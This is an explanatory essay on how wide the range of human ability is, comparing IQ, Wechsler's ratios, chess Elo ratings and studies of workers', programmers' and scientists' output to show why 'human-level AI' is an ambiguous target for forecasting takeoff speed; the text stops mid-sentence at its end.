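# How wide the range of human intelligence is, and why "human-level AI" is an ambiguous target

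## The dispute over how wide the human range is

People differ in how well they learn, reason, calculate and plan. The human range on a task is the span of performance from the weakest to the best people in a stated population, such as all adults or all registered chess players. Psychologists have long studied this range to compare people with one another. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) care about it because they describe the future of their field by comparing machines with people. Human-level AI is AI that matches people at what people can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

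All sides agree that people differ in ability, but they disagree about how large those differences are compared with the gap between people and animals or weaker machines, and the gap between people and any minds that could surpass them. If the human range is narrow, it hardly matters which person "human-level" refers to, because a machine that matches the least able person would soon surpass the most able. A wide range would mean that the term covers machines of very different ability, and these may be years of work apart.

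### Two drawings of the same line

The argument usually starts from a drawing of a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" (the debate's unkind label for a person of very low ability) and Albert Einstein placed along it, least intelligent on the left. In one version, here called the even line, the four are roughly evenly spaced. In the other, the crowded line, the two humans almost coincide, the animals are a little way to their left, and the line extends far past Einstein.

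Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, drew the crowded line in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He also drew the even line there, to show what other people assume. He credited Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, with noticing that some academics seem to think this way when they discuss transhumanism, the idea that technology could take people beyond their present biological limits. He also wrote that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, when shown the crowded line at the Singularity Summit, a 2006 conference, objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. The essay gives no reasons for Hofstadter's view, so it offers no defence of the even line.

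Yudkowsky gave reasons, mostly anatomical, for placing all humans close together on the scale of intelligence. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A few genetic "engine tweaks" may separate them, while far more separates either man from a chimpanzee. He argued that we think the human range is wide because we only deal socially with other humans, and added that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart.

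That last remark is weaker than it sounds. Someone who has never played chess can't tell a good club player from the world champion, even though the champion plays far better. The list of brain parts is weak evidence too, since a chimpanzee also has all three. The case depends on how much the parts differ from one brain to another, which the list doesn't show.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Bostrom thought the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. This compares the human range with the space above it, whereas Yudkowsky had also compared it with the space below.

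Scott Alexander put dates on both drawings in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. Someone with the even line in mind will expect an ordinary person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. Someone with the crowded line in mind has to allow for an ordinary person's level on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein's on January 2nd. (He meant the dates as illustration, and nobody should read them as a forecast.)

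If AI took a decade to move through the human range, people would have time to work with mediocre systems, learn how they fail and write some rules before the outstanding ones arrived. They would have no time for this if it took a single day, and anyone who had planned to start preparing once AI was about as capable as an ordinary person would have started too late. This is why Alexander called the prospect disorienting and, if the AI's goals were badly matched to ours, dangerous.

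These outcomes are usually called slow and fast takeoff. Alexander's earlier *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a slow takeoff as a very gradual passage from below human level to above it. In a fast takeoff, progress reaches a critical mass somewhere around human level and then accelerates. AI could cross the human range quickly either because the range is narrow or because progress is fast, and the image of humans crowded together on a line bears only on how narrow the range is. According to Brundage, Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but wanted people to take a fast or moderate one quite seriously, partly because a single project that got far enough ahead might achieve its goals, whatever they were, on a global scale.

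### The claim that the range is large

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, took the other side in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She expected AI to take a good while to get from a normal human level to Einstein's, because programs for particular tasks had mostly moved through the human range gradually, over decades in the case of chess. If overall ability combines many such skills, each crossing the range at a different time, she argued, it probably won't rise much faster than the individual skills do.

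If general ability is something like an average of skills, that seems right. It seems less clear if general ability depends on having every skill a job needs, because a system could then look useless at the whole job for years and become good at it soon after gaining the last skill. Grace herself named other ways general AI might depart from the pattern. Better algorithms or more training data might drive its progress, whereas faster hardware may have driven progress in board games. And whatever methods human brains use might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do.

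In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts says that the range seems "large relative to the space below it", as measured by performance on tasks people care about. Because the claim is about performance, it is compatible with human brains being extremely similar, and AI Impacts grants that they are. The page explicitly leaves aside how far above people intelligence could go.

The strongest version of this view gives a third drawing, with the animals close together at the left and the humans spread out. Alexander, who had found the crowded line very convincing until he read the AI Impacts material, made up numbers for such a scale. A mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project progresses at a steady rate and takes five years to reach the chimpanzee, it gains four points a year. It reaches the village idiot seven and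 a half years later and Einstein thirty-seven and a half years after that. If Einstein instead scores 51, in keeping with the crowded line, that last stretch takes three months.

### What the drawings run together

None of these lines has a unit, so it is unclear what a distance along them measures. In his first summary of the case for the crowded line, Alexander wrote that the gap between mice and chimpanzees dwarfs the gap between an average person and Einstein on any objective measure, giving as examples the evolutionary work involved, the number of neurons, differences in brain structure and performance on various tasks. These are measures of different things, and the claim could be true for one and false for another.

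To judge how widely people differ in performance, AI Impacts relies on the rough, intuitive ranking people have in mind when they speak of animal or superhuman intelligence. It acknowledges that it has no general measure that would hold across all possible minds. Performance on a single task can be measured better, by counting problems solved or games won.

The width of the human range can mean how much people's brains differ in design. Yudkowsky was talking about this difference, which he described as distance "in the space of brain designs".

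Another way to measure the range is by *development effort*, the research, computing power and time it takes to get from a machine at one level to a machine at another. AI Impacts proposes no formal unit for this either, but compares the human range with other steps, such as from a mouse to a human or from a rock to a mouse.

The similarity between human brains doesn't show that engineers who can build one could build another with only a little more work. Similar designs can perform very differently, and a small difference in design may still be hard to find. In human brains, the differences in performance come from genes, training and much else. AI Impacts offers the good counterexample of a brain-dead person, whose brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's. Nobody would conclude that an AI at the level of a dead human is nearly an AI at the level of a living one.

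Inferring effort from performance is no safer. A wide spread of results among people shows that similar brains can perform very differently, but it doesn't show what an engineer would have to do to reproduce that variation. AI Impacts says that one can conclude very little about the pace of AI from human differences without knowing more about where they come from. So neither camp's most natural argument directly addresses the question that worries people, which is how long AI will take to cross the human range. That depends on effort, while Yudkowsky's argument from anatomy is about design and the AI Impacts claim is about performance.

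How long it takes to improve a system depends on more than effort. Bostrom's book gives a simple formula, which Brundage summarises: the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of improving it).

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improvement

The width of the human range does not by itself determine how quickly AI will cross it. Suppose the crossing takes 100 units of work and the world's researchers supply 10 units a year, so that it would take ten years. If AI systems become good enough to do research themselves halfway through, and raise the supply to 100 units a year, the second half takes six months instead of five years. Someone who believes the range is wide can therefore still expect a fast takeoff. A narrow range is also compatible with a slow takeoff, if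 the difficulty rises steeply within it. AI Impacts concedes that past crossing times are a poorer guide if AI starts improving itself, but holds that the size of the range relative to the space below it should still be informative.

How far intelligence could extend above the smartest person is a separate question from how far the village idiot is from Einstein. People could differ enormously and still all be near the bottom of what is possible, or differ very little and be close to a ceiling. Yudkowsky put things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, at the right-hand end of the line. Bostrom argued that digital minds would have enormous advantages because one can copy them, edit them and give them more memory and processing power. On the other side, Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought a wall of growing complexity might stop machines and people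 alike. In that case, we might end up with computers about as smart as we are that have quicker access to more knowledge. Much of the appeal of Yudkowsky's crowded line seems to come from the long empty stretch on its right, but a reader can accept that the stretch is there and still think Hofstadter had a point.

All the drawings also rely on the assumption that intelligences can be ranked in a single order from less to more. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of an exponential "intelligence explosion" often relies on it too, since plotting intelligence against time requires an ordered scale of intelligence. A system that beats every person at one task and fails a child's version of another has no obvious place on such a scale.

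### Places within the range

We can say more exactly where a person stands on a single task within a stated population. If five adults each get ten minutes of multiplication problems and solve 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26 of them, the mean is 20. The standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is roughly the typical distance from the mean. It is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. Here the distances are 6, 2, 0, 2 and 6, and their squares average 16, so the SD is 4 problems.

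Suppose a whole city takes the same test, with the same mean and SD, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which most people are near the middle and fewer are towards either end. About 84% of people will then score below 24, one SD above the mean, and about 98% below 28, two SDs above it. Someone who scores 24 is therefore at about the 84th percentile, which means they do better than about 84% of the population.

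On this test, the bottom of the range is the adults who can only just do the task and get one or two products right in the ten minutes. It excludes people who can't attempt the task, because a range that included everyone alive, even people in comas, would reach down to zero on nearly everything. The middle is the population median, which here is 20. The top is the best few people alive, who would be calculating prodigies who multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Quite possibly none of them lives in the city.

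"The village idiot" and "Einstein" are loose names for the bottom and top of the human range. "Einstein" is especially loose because the best physicist alive may be unremarkable at multiplication. The standard deviation (SD) is calculated from the differences among the people who took the test, so a gap of three SDs between two of them doesn't show whether that gap is large or small compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

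## Why the width depends on the scale

IQ, the best-known measure of intelligence, only compares people with one another, as the standard deviation does. Chess ratings and counts of problems solved are more useful for comparing people with machines, but the human range can look wide on one of these scales and tiny on another.

### How testers make an IQ score

Testers first give the test to a norming sample, a large group meant to represent the population at each age. They then work out where a new test-taker would rank among people of the same age, and how many SDs from the mean that rank would be on a normal curve. If z is that number of SDs,

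IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Someone who does better than 84% of people of the same age has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. Someone who does better than 98% has a z of about 2 and an IQ of about 130.

This conversion preserves only people's ranks. Suppose the people at the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles solve 20, 24 and 28 problems, which gives them IQs of 100, 115 and 130. If they had solved 20, 40 and 400 problems instead, and everyone had kept the same rank, their IQs would be the same. Test makers choose the bell shape and the SD of 15, so a population whose members barely differed would have the same spread of IQs as one whose members differed enormously. We therefore can't use IQ to determine how wide the human range is.

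Nor is an IQ of 150 "1.5 times" an IQ of 100. The 100 is only a label for the average, and an IQ of zero does not mean an absence of intelligence. If test makers had put the average at 1,000 and kept the SD of 15, the same two people would score 1,050 and 1,000, and one would seem 5% cleverer than the other. (IQ did begin as a true quotient, a child's "mental age" divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. But a ten-year-old who performs like an average fifteen-year-old doesn't thereby have one and a half times as much intelligence as other ten-year-olds.)

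It is less clear whether differences in IQ mean anything. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), a page from a company that sells an IQ test, rules out ratios but holds that the ten points between 80 and 90 are the same difference in intelligence as the ten between 110 and 120. The two gaps are the same distance on the normal curve, and they are the same amount of intelligence if intelligence really has that distribution. The scores can't show that it does, because the test makers fitted them to the curve. They could instead have spaced the scores so that each step multiplied the odds of some achievement, such as winning a Fields Medal in mathematics, by the same factor. The gaps between the top scores might then look quite different.

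IQ loses meaning at the extremes because there are too few people to rank. The second edition of the Differential Ability Scales, a test for children and teenagers, was normed on 3,480 of them and allows scores up to 170. On a normal curve, only about one person in 650,000 scores that high, so the sample almost certainly included nobody who did. The few most intelligent people alive would be about six SDs above the mean, at an IQ of around 190, and no test has a large enough sample to place them. At the low end, tests don't have enough easy questions, so people who fail all of them get the same score even if their abilities differ a good deal. Scores are imprecise even near the middle. One pupil got 90, 95 and 111 on three major tests.

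### Wechsler's ratios

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935, revised 1952), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure the range directly by dividing high values by low ones. This makes sense on a ratio scale (one with a true zero), such as height or weight.

William Stephenson's 1936 review of *The Range of Human Capacities* describes the method. Wechsler collected some ninety major studies, with samples of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people, and compared the 2nd and the 999th person in each 1,000. He avoided the SD because hardly any of his data followed a normal curve. The second-shortest of every thousand American soldiers, for example, was 152.6 cm tall, and a ratio of 1.28 puts the second-tallest at about 195 cm. These are some of the ratios that Stephenson reports:

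| Trait | High value ÷ low value |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us think. He had earlier suggested that the largest differences between people came to a ratio of 2.718, the mathematical constant e. In his later book, the ratios seemed to cluster at powers of 1.26. Stephenson suspected that Wechsler was unconsciously looking for perfection in the numbers, although he thought the clustering might be real.

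Wechsler dropped the first and last person in each thousand, which reduced the influence of measurement errors but also removed the top of the human range. In a world of eight billion people, eight million are above his cut. His ratio for height is 1.28, while AI Impacts gives a factor of about four for the whole of humanity. His samples also left people out, since armies normally reject some candidates.

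The choice of unit matters even for bodily measurements. Wechsler's ratio is 1.28 for height and 2.44 for weight. Geometry explains most of the difference, since a person scaled up by 1.28 in every direction weighs 1.28³, or about 2.1, times as much. For body temperature, the Celsius scale has no true zero. A ratio of 1.04 would fit readings of 36.2 and 37.7 °C, but the same readings in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, have a ratio of 1.005.

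The figure for IQ is worse, because IQ isn't a ratio scale. With modern scoring, the 2nd and 999th person in a thousand would have IQs of about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. Any population would give that ratio, because the scoring sets the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If they were set at 500 and 100, the same two people's scores would have a ratio of 3.7.

Stephenson accepted the small ratios for physical traits but not for mental ones. He wrote that on an intelligence test University College London gave its applicants, the 2nd and 999th people scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He thought everything depended on what one takes to be "units of amount". He also claimed that a longer exam would push the two scores further apart. It would increase the difference, but the ratio would still be eight if both people kept working at the same pace.

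The choice of questions does change the ratio. If we add 100 questions that everybody gets right, scores of 50 and 400 become 150 and 500, and the ratio falls from 8 to 3.3. If we instead remove 50 questions that both people got right, the scores become 0 and 350, which have no ratio. A score of zero means only that the person solved none of the questions on the test, so counting correct answers gives a ratio scale for answers but not for ability.

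Wechsler treated "capacity" as a synonym of "ability". Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, points out that the capacity of a car's trunk is what it could hold, whatever is in it today. He broadly agrees that an IQ score measures present ability, but objects that calling it a capacity suggests potential. Wechsler's figure of 2.50 for card sorting may therefore partly reflect practice, and it doesn't show how far apart the same people would be if they had all practised.

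It may not matter much that the ratios are small if small differences have large effects. Wechsler himself believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this advantage leads to vastly greater output.

### Chess ratings and odds

Chess players use Elo ratings, which come from wins, draws and losses. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

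expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each expect to score half a point per game. A 400-point rating lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which is ten times the weaker player's. With an 800-point lead the ratio is 100 to 1, and with a lead of d points it is 10^(d/400) to 1.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at around 800 Elo and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. Under the Elo formula, this 2,082-point difference gives Carlsen nominal odds of 10^(2,082/400), or about 160,000 to 1, against the beginner. Elo has no true zero, and adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction, so the ratio of 2882 to 800 does not mean that Carlsen is 3.6 times as good.

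The odds of 160,000 to 1 have not been measured directly, because people mostly play opponents fairly near their own level. They are estimated from a chain of players in which the beginner loses to a slightly better player, who loses to a club player, and so on up to Carlsen. The formula multiplies the odds at every link, so small errors multiply too. If the real odds for each 400 points were 8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, the total would fall to about 50,000 to 1. Over that many games, Carlsen's health would probably affect the results more than anything the beginner did.

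The rating of a "beginner" is also a loose convention. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, suggests around 1000, and that change alone reduces the odds to about 50,000 to 1. Germany's national rating system, which works much like Elo, puts beginners at about 500. If its points were equivalent to Elo points, the odds would be around 900,000 to 1. All these figures make the range look wide, but none is precise enough to quote to two significant digits.

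Computers now play far better than Carlsen. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs, put Stockfish 17.1 first on its May blitz list, with a rating of 3792. That is 910 points above Carlsen's record, which gives Stockfish nominal odds of about 190 to 1. If these ratings are taken at face value, Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is less than half of Carlsen's lead over a beginner.

That figure depends on the rating list, so it shouldn't be taken quite at face value. The same version of Stockfish was rated about 3683 in a 2025 post by CEGT, another testing group, and 4081 on a list from CCRL (2025) for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Those ratings would mean leads of about 800 and 1,200 points over 2882, or odds of 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. CCRL (2026) strongly advises readers to look at several lists.

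The bigger problem is that these programs play each other rather than people, so their ratings are linked to Carlsen's much more weakly than Carlsen's is to a beginner's. Pohl (2026), who runs his own rating list, writes that there have been no "realistic" Elo numbers for programs since they became superhuman. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and fixes Stockfish 19's rating at 3905.

Draws can also hide differences in strength. In a forum discussion, *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, explained that the top programs search so deeply that they rarely outplay each other, and that the many draws compress their ratings. If one program wins two games in a hundred against another and draws the rest, it scores 0.51, and the Elo formula gives it a lead of seven points. An Elo gap measures how often one player beats another, so near the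 top it may be a poor guide to how much better one player understands the game.

### The same three people on two lines

Suppose three adults take a ten-minute multiplication test. Ann solves 2 problems, Ben solves 20 and Cleo, a calculating prodigy, solves 200. A slow machine solves 20,000. On an additive scale, equal distances mean equal differences, so the step from 2 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 38. On a multiplicative (or logarithmic) scale, equal distances mean equal ratios, so the step from 2 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 200.

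| | Problems solved | Position on an additive line from 0 to 20,000 | Position on a multiplicative line from 2 to 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0.01% | 0% |
| Ben | 20 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Cleo | 200 | 1% | 50% |
| The machine | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |

All three people fall in the first hundredth of the additive line, much as Yudkowsky drew his village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. On the multiplicative line, the same three people span half the length.

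Comparing the human range with the space below Ann gives the opposite result. On the additive scale, she is only 2 problems above zero but 198 below Cleo, so the human range is far wider than the space below it. AI Impacts makes this comparison, and on an additive scale it gives the same result for almost any task at which the weakest people score close to zero. A multiplicative scale never reaches zero, so there is no limit to how far below Ann a machine could be. A machine that solves one problem in every fifty tests is as far below her on that scale as Cleo is above her.

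Each additional Elo point multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so a gap of 2,082 points means odds of 160,000 to 1. An additional IQ point doesn't add a fixed amount to anything a person does, or multiply it by a fixed factor.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to build ratio scales for comparing AI systems with the demands of a task. They argue that measuring AI requires a true zero because engineers can reduce a system's computing power to zero, whereas social scientists can manage without one because no human has zero ability. Their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. A question at level 0 doesn't require the ability or knowledge being measured. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary,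 middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at that level.

By this rule, one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 can answer a level 6 question. Zhou and colleagues want to be able to say that level 6 demands twice as much as level 3, but one could just as well say that the ability to answer level 6 questions is a thousand times rarer. The "twice" comes from counting factors of ten, and they acknowledge that future work could calibrate whether ten is the right factor for each ability. Unlike IQ, the scales can be used to compare people and machines, but their units are still based on how rare an ability is among humans.

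### Choosing a scale for a question

A school with thirty places that wants the thirty ablest applicants only needs to rank them. Percentiles or IQ scores do this well enough, apart from measurement error, and it doesn't matter that they don't measure how much abler the first applicant is than the thirtieth.

An employer usually cares about output, so the right scale is a count with a true zero, such as problems solved per hour. The additive line is better if the output simply adds up. For example, ten people like Ben solve as many multiplication problems as one Cleo. (A multiplicative scale is often handier for describing how output varies between workers, since in some jobs the logarithm of output is closer to a normal curve than output itself.) Adding people doesn't help if a task needs one person who is good enough. A hundred chess beginners voting on each move won't beat Carlsen, and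 a count of what each can do alone wouldn't show this.

Elo is the obvious choice for contests, as long as actual games link the players, either directly or through a chain of opponents. For a company whose AI has to outwit a rival's, or a government worried about losing to a rival, the odds of winning are more useful than the number of tasks each system can complete.

None of these scales measures development effort. A hundred Elo points may be easy to gain at one level and very hard at another. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs needed about 49 years to get from a beginner's level to a superhuman one. That estimate required a record of what the programs could do in each year, and nobody could have worked it out from the 2,082 points alone. Similarly, a forecaster who converts computing power into SDs of human ability first has to find out how much computing power a gain of one SD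 requires, and whether the next will require the same amount.

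## How much more the best people produce than the average

Researchers have measured the output of mail carriers, programmers and physicists, and their figures for the best people range from less than one and a half times the average to more than seven times. The larger ratios people quote usually compare the best with the worst rather than with the average.

### Ordinary jobs

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) gathered earlier measurements of workers' output and expressed the standard deviation in each job as a percentage of the average output. The standard deviation was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Complexity here means how much information the worker has to process. Mail carriers are at the low end, cooks in the middle, and lawyers and physicians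 at the top. Sales jobs, which the paper treated separately, had a considerably larger spread.

Hunter and colleagues adjusted the raw figures for two distortions. Counting output for only a week makes workers look more different than they are, because some have a lucky week. Employers also turn away the weakest applicants, so the people they hire differ less than the people who apply. The adjusted percentages therefore describe everyone who applies for such jobs, including those who don't get them.

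If output follows a normal curve, these percentages give the output of a worker at any percentile. A worker at the 99th percentile is 2.33 SDs above the mean, so in a medium-complexity job they produce about 1.7 times the average (1 + 2.33 × 0.32).

| Complexity of the job | SD as a share of average output | Output at the 84th percentile (average = 1) | Output at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
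| Low | 19% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| High | 48% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because a normal curve with an SD of 48% would give about 2% of physicians a negative output. Hunter and colleagues reported that output in the complex jobs did not look normal. If the logarithm of output is normal instead, a physician at the 99th percentile produces about 2.6 times the average. Under either assumption, the best physician in a hundred produces two to three times as much as the average one, to the extent that a physician's output can be measured. Counting patients treated would underrate a doctor who sees fewer patients but diagnoses them more accurately.

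In their literature review *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd described the same data by the share of total output that comes from the top 1% of workers. They put it at 3.7% for medium-complexity jobs and compared this with the top 1% of scientists with long careers, who write 4.0% of that group's papers. They concluded that the two distributions are not very different. But a normal curve with an SD of 32% gives the top 1% only about 1.85% of the total, half their figure, and their numbers for low-complexity jobs are also double what they should be. With the correction, the top 1% of scientists produce about twice as large a share of their group's output as the top 1% of workers in medium-complexity jobs, such as cooks. Daniel and Todd warn readers to check any number they want to rely on.

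### The dispute over power laws

Personnel psychologists have mostly assumed that performance at work follows a normal curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that it follows a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. In a power law, the share of people who produce more than some amount x is

share above x = (minimum ÷ x)^α

where α is a constant that sets how quickly high producers become rare. If α is 2, a quarter of people produce more than twice the minimum, one in a hundred produces more than ten times the minimum, and one in ten thousand more than a hundred times. Extreme performers are rare but there are always some. On a normal curve with an SD of 32%, a worker who produces ten times the average would be 28 SDs above the mean, and nobody would ever meet one.

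O'Boyle and Aguinis collected 198 samples totalling 633,263 people. They fitted a normal curve and a power law to each sample and used a chi-square statistic to measure how far each curve was from the actual counts. Their largest group was 490,185 researchers who had published in the top five journals of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted better in all 54 fields. Among 25,006 authors in agriculture, the normal curve predicted that about 35 would have ten or more papers, but 460 did. The power law also fitted better in all 42 samples of entertainers. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, the normal curve predicted that five would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did. For politicians, whose performance was measured by how often they were elected or how long they had served, the power law fitted better in 31 of 42 samples.

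These misses are large, but they don't show that a power law is right, because any lopsided curve would have fit better than the normal curve. The agriculture authors had a mean of 1.91 papers and an SD of 2.54, so a normal curve puts more than a fifth of them below zero papers. Daniel and Todd stress that it is hard to tell a power law from other lopsided distributions, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of output is normally distributed.

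Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results may have come from the measures. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to infer how job performance is distributed, including that it reflects what workers actually do and combines many pieces of behaviour. According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, their case also concerned samples drawn only from the upper tail of a normal distribution. Suppose a study includes only people more than two SDs above the mean. About 94% of them will be less than three SDs above it, nearly 6% will be between three and four, and about one in 700 will be higher still. A histogram of this group has a tall bar at the left and a thin tail to the right, even though the population is normally distributed. A sample of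 Grammy nominees leaves out musicians who were never nominated, and the sample of researchers leaves out those who never published in a top journal.

Selection may not fully explain the lopsided shape, since the tail of a normal curve still thins out much faster than that of a power law. Differences in opportunity probably explain more. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the career points of 3,932 professional basketball players and again found a lopsided curve. But Daniel and Todd report that Beck and colleagues found no heavy tail in points per minute on court. Coaches give better players more minutes and clubs give them longer careers, so a moderate difference in scoring rate leads to a very large difference in career points. The politicians are a similar case. All eleven samples in which the normal curve fitted better were snapshots of the members sitting in one year. The power law fitted better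 in every sample that covered a legislature's history over many years, and in a small majority of the snapshots.

O'Boyle and Aguinis had a good reason to prefer counts to supervisors' ratings. Employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, or "correct" the ratings afterwards to fit one, so the ratings would look normally distributed however the workers performed. The two sides may also want to measure different things. A record company wants to know who sells the most albums, so the career total is the right number for it even if luck and marketing produced half of those sales. A rate measured with everyone given the same time and task is better for finding out how much people differ in ability.

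### The 28-to-1 programmer

Programmers come close to this ideal, since several can write the same program. The best-known result comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which reported on twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience. The study tested whether people debug faster when they work directly at a terminal ("online") than when they hand in a program and wait two hours for the result ("offline"). Each programmer wrote and debugged one program that solved algebraic equations and another that found the way through a maze, one online and the other offline. Debugging time was measured from when the program compiled without serious errors to when it handled a standard set of test inputs.

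Programmers worked faster online than offline, but the differences between individuals were larger. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, the famous ratio of 28 to 1. Writing the maze program took between 2 and 50 hours, a ratio of 25 to 1. The finished programs differed less. The longest algebra program was about six times the length of the shortest, and the slowest took about five times as long to run as the fastest.

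*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) reanalyzes the raw data. The ratio of 28 pools the online and offline groups, so it compares people who could test their programs without a long wait to people who had to wait two hours for every test run and had that time counted as work. Within a single group, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers also ignored the recommended language and wrote in assembly, which is much more laborious, and two of those three were the slowest of all. Without the assembly programmers, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

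Even 9.5 to 1 compares one extreme person with another, and such ratios tend to grow with the size of the sample because a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow. Prechelt preferred to split each group into a faster and a slower half and compare the typical person in each, which gives 3.3 to 1 for debugging the algebra program. He assembled 1,491 work times from 614 people who had done 61 different tasks in software experiments. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The differences were larger for writing programs than for maintaining or reviewing them. Most of these people were students with similar training, so working programmers may differ more, but a field study of 166 professionals at 35 organisations had found nearly the same ratio between halves, 1.9.

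Another limit of Prechelt's data is that many of the experiments did not require everyone to finish the task correctly, so someone who handed in a bad program early would look like a fast programmer. Still, the SD of work time was typically about half the mean. That is close to the 48% that Hunter and colleagues found for output in complex jobs, although time and output are not quite the same measure.

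The direction of these ratios is easy to get wrong. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses later data from Prechelt, in which programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours to solve the same task in Java. The person at the 90th percentile took 3.7 times as long as the median person, which means that a poor programmer takes almost four times as long as a typical one. The paper instead concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. A quarter of the group finished within 7.25 hours and three-quarters within 18.5, so the median lies between those two times, and even the fastest person was only between 1.9 and 4.9 times as fast as the median.

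Sackman and colleagues had noticed the same lopsidedness and thought employers could save a great deal by finding the poor performers. According to Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*, which summarises an article from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, much of the apparent variation comes from a few very poor performers and from day-to-day changes in each person's productivity. In routine programming, then, the worst programmers seem to be further from the average than the best are. But routine tasks can't measure how much better the best people are at designing something that an average programmer couldn't design at all.

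### Why scientific output is so unequal

In 1957 William Shockley, a physicist who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, published a study of how many papers the staff of research laboratories wrote. He later became notorious for his views on race and heredity, which were separate from this study. He found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. AI Impacts notes that the least productive were also the most numerous.

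Shockley suggested that such ratios could arise without any enormous difference in talent. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write well enough, profit from criticism, submit the paper to a journal and persist with the revisions. A scientist who fails at any one of these publishes nothing, however good he or she is at the rest. Shockley therefore multiplied the factors instead of adding them:

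output = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × … × F₈

If one scientist is 50% better than another at each of the eight steps, the ratio of their outputs after one step is 1.5, after two steps 2.25, after four steps about 5.1 and after all eight

1.5⁸ ≈ 26

If the same advantages added up, the better scientist would produce only 50% more. Multiplying them also makes the distribution of output lopsided. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so output tends towards a log-normal one.

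The example depends on one person having all eight advantages. In the discussion under *How much does performance differ between people*, a commenter multiplied two independent factors that each varied as IQ scores do, with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. The top 1% of people then accounted for only 1.6% of the total, about the same as in an ordinary job. With eight independent factors of this spread, the person at the 99th percentile would produce about 2.7 times the median, because very few people are well above average on all eight. If the factors were perfectly correlated, that person would be 35% above average on each and would produce about 11 times the median. Shockley's argument therefore works only if the factors vary much more than IQ scores do or the advantages tend to occur in the same people. He offered it as a possible explanation of the counts and had no separate measurements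 of the factors.

Later researchers tested a simpler model of this kind on citations, the number of times other papers refer to a paper. Daniel and Todd describe work by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who used more than 450,000 physics papers published between 1893 and 2010 and picked out 2,887 physicists with long careers. In their model,

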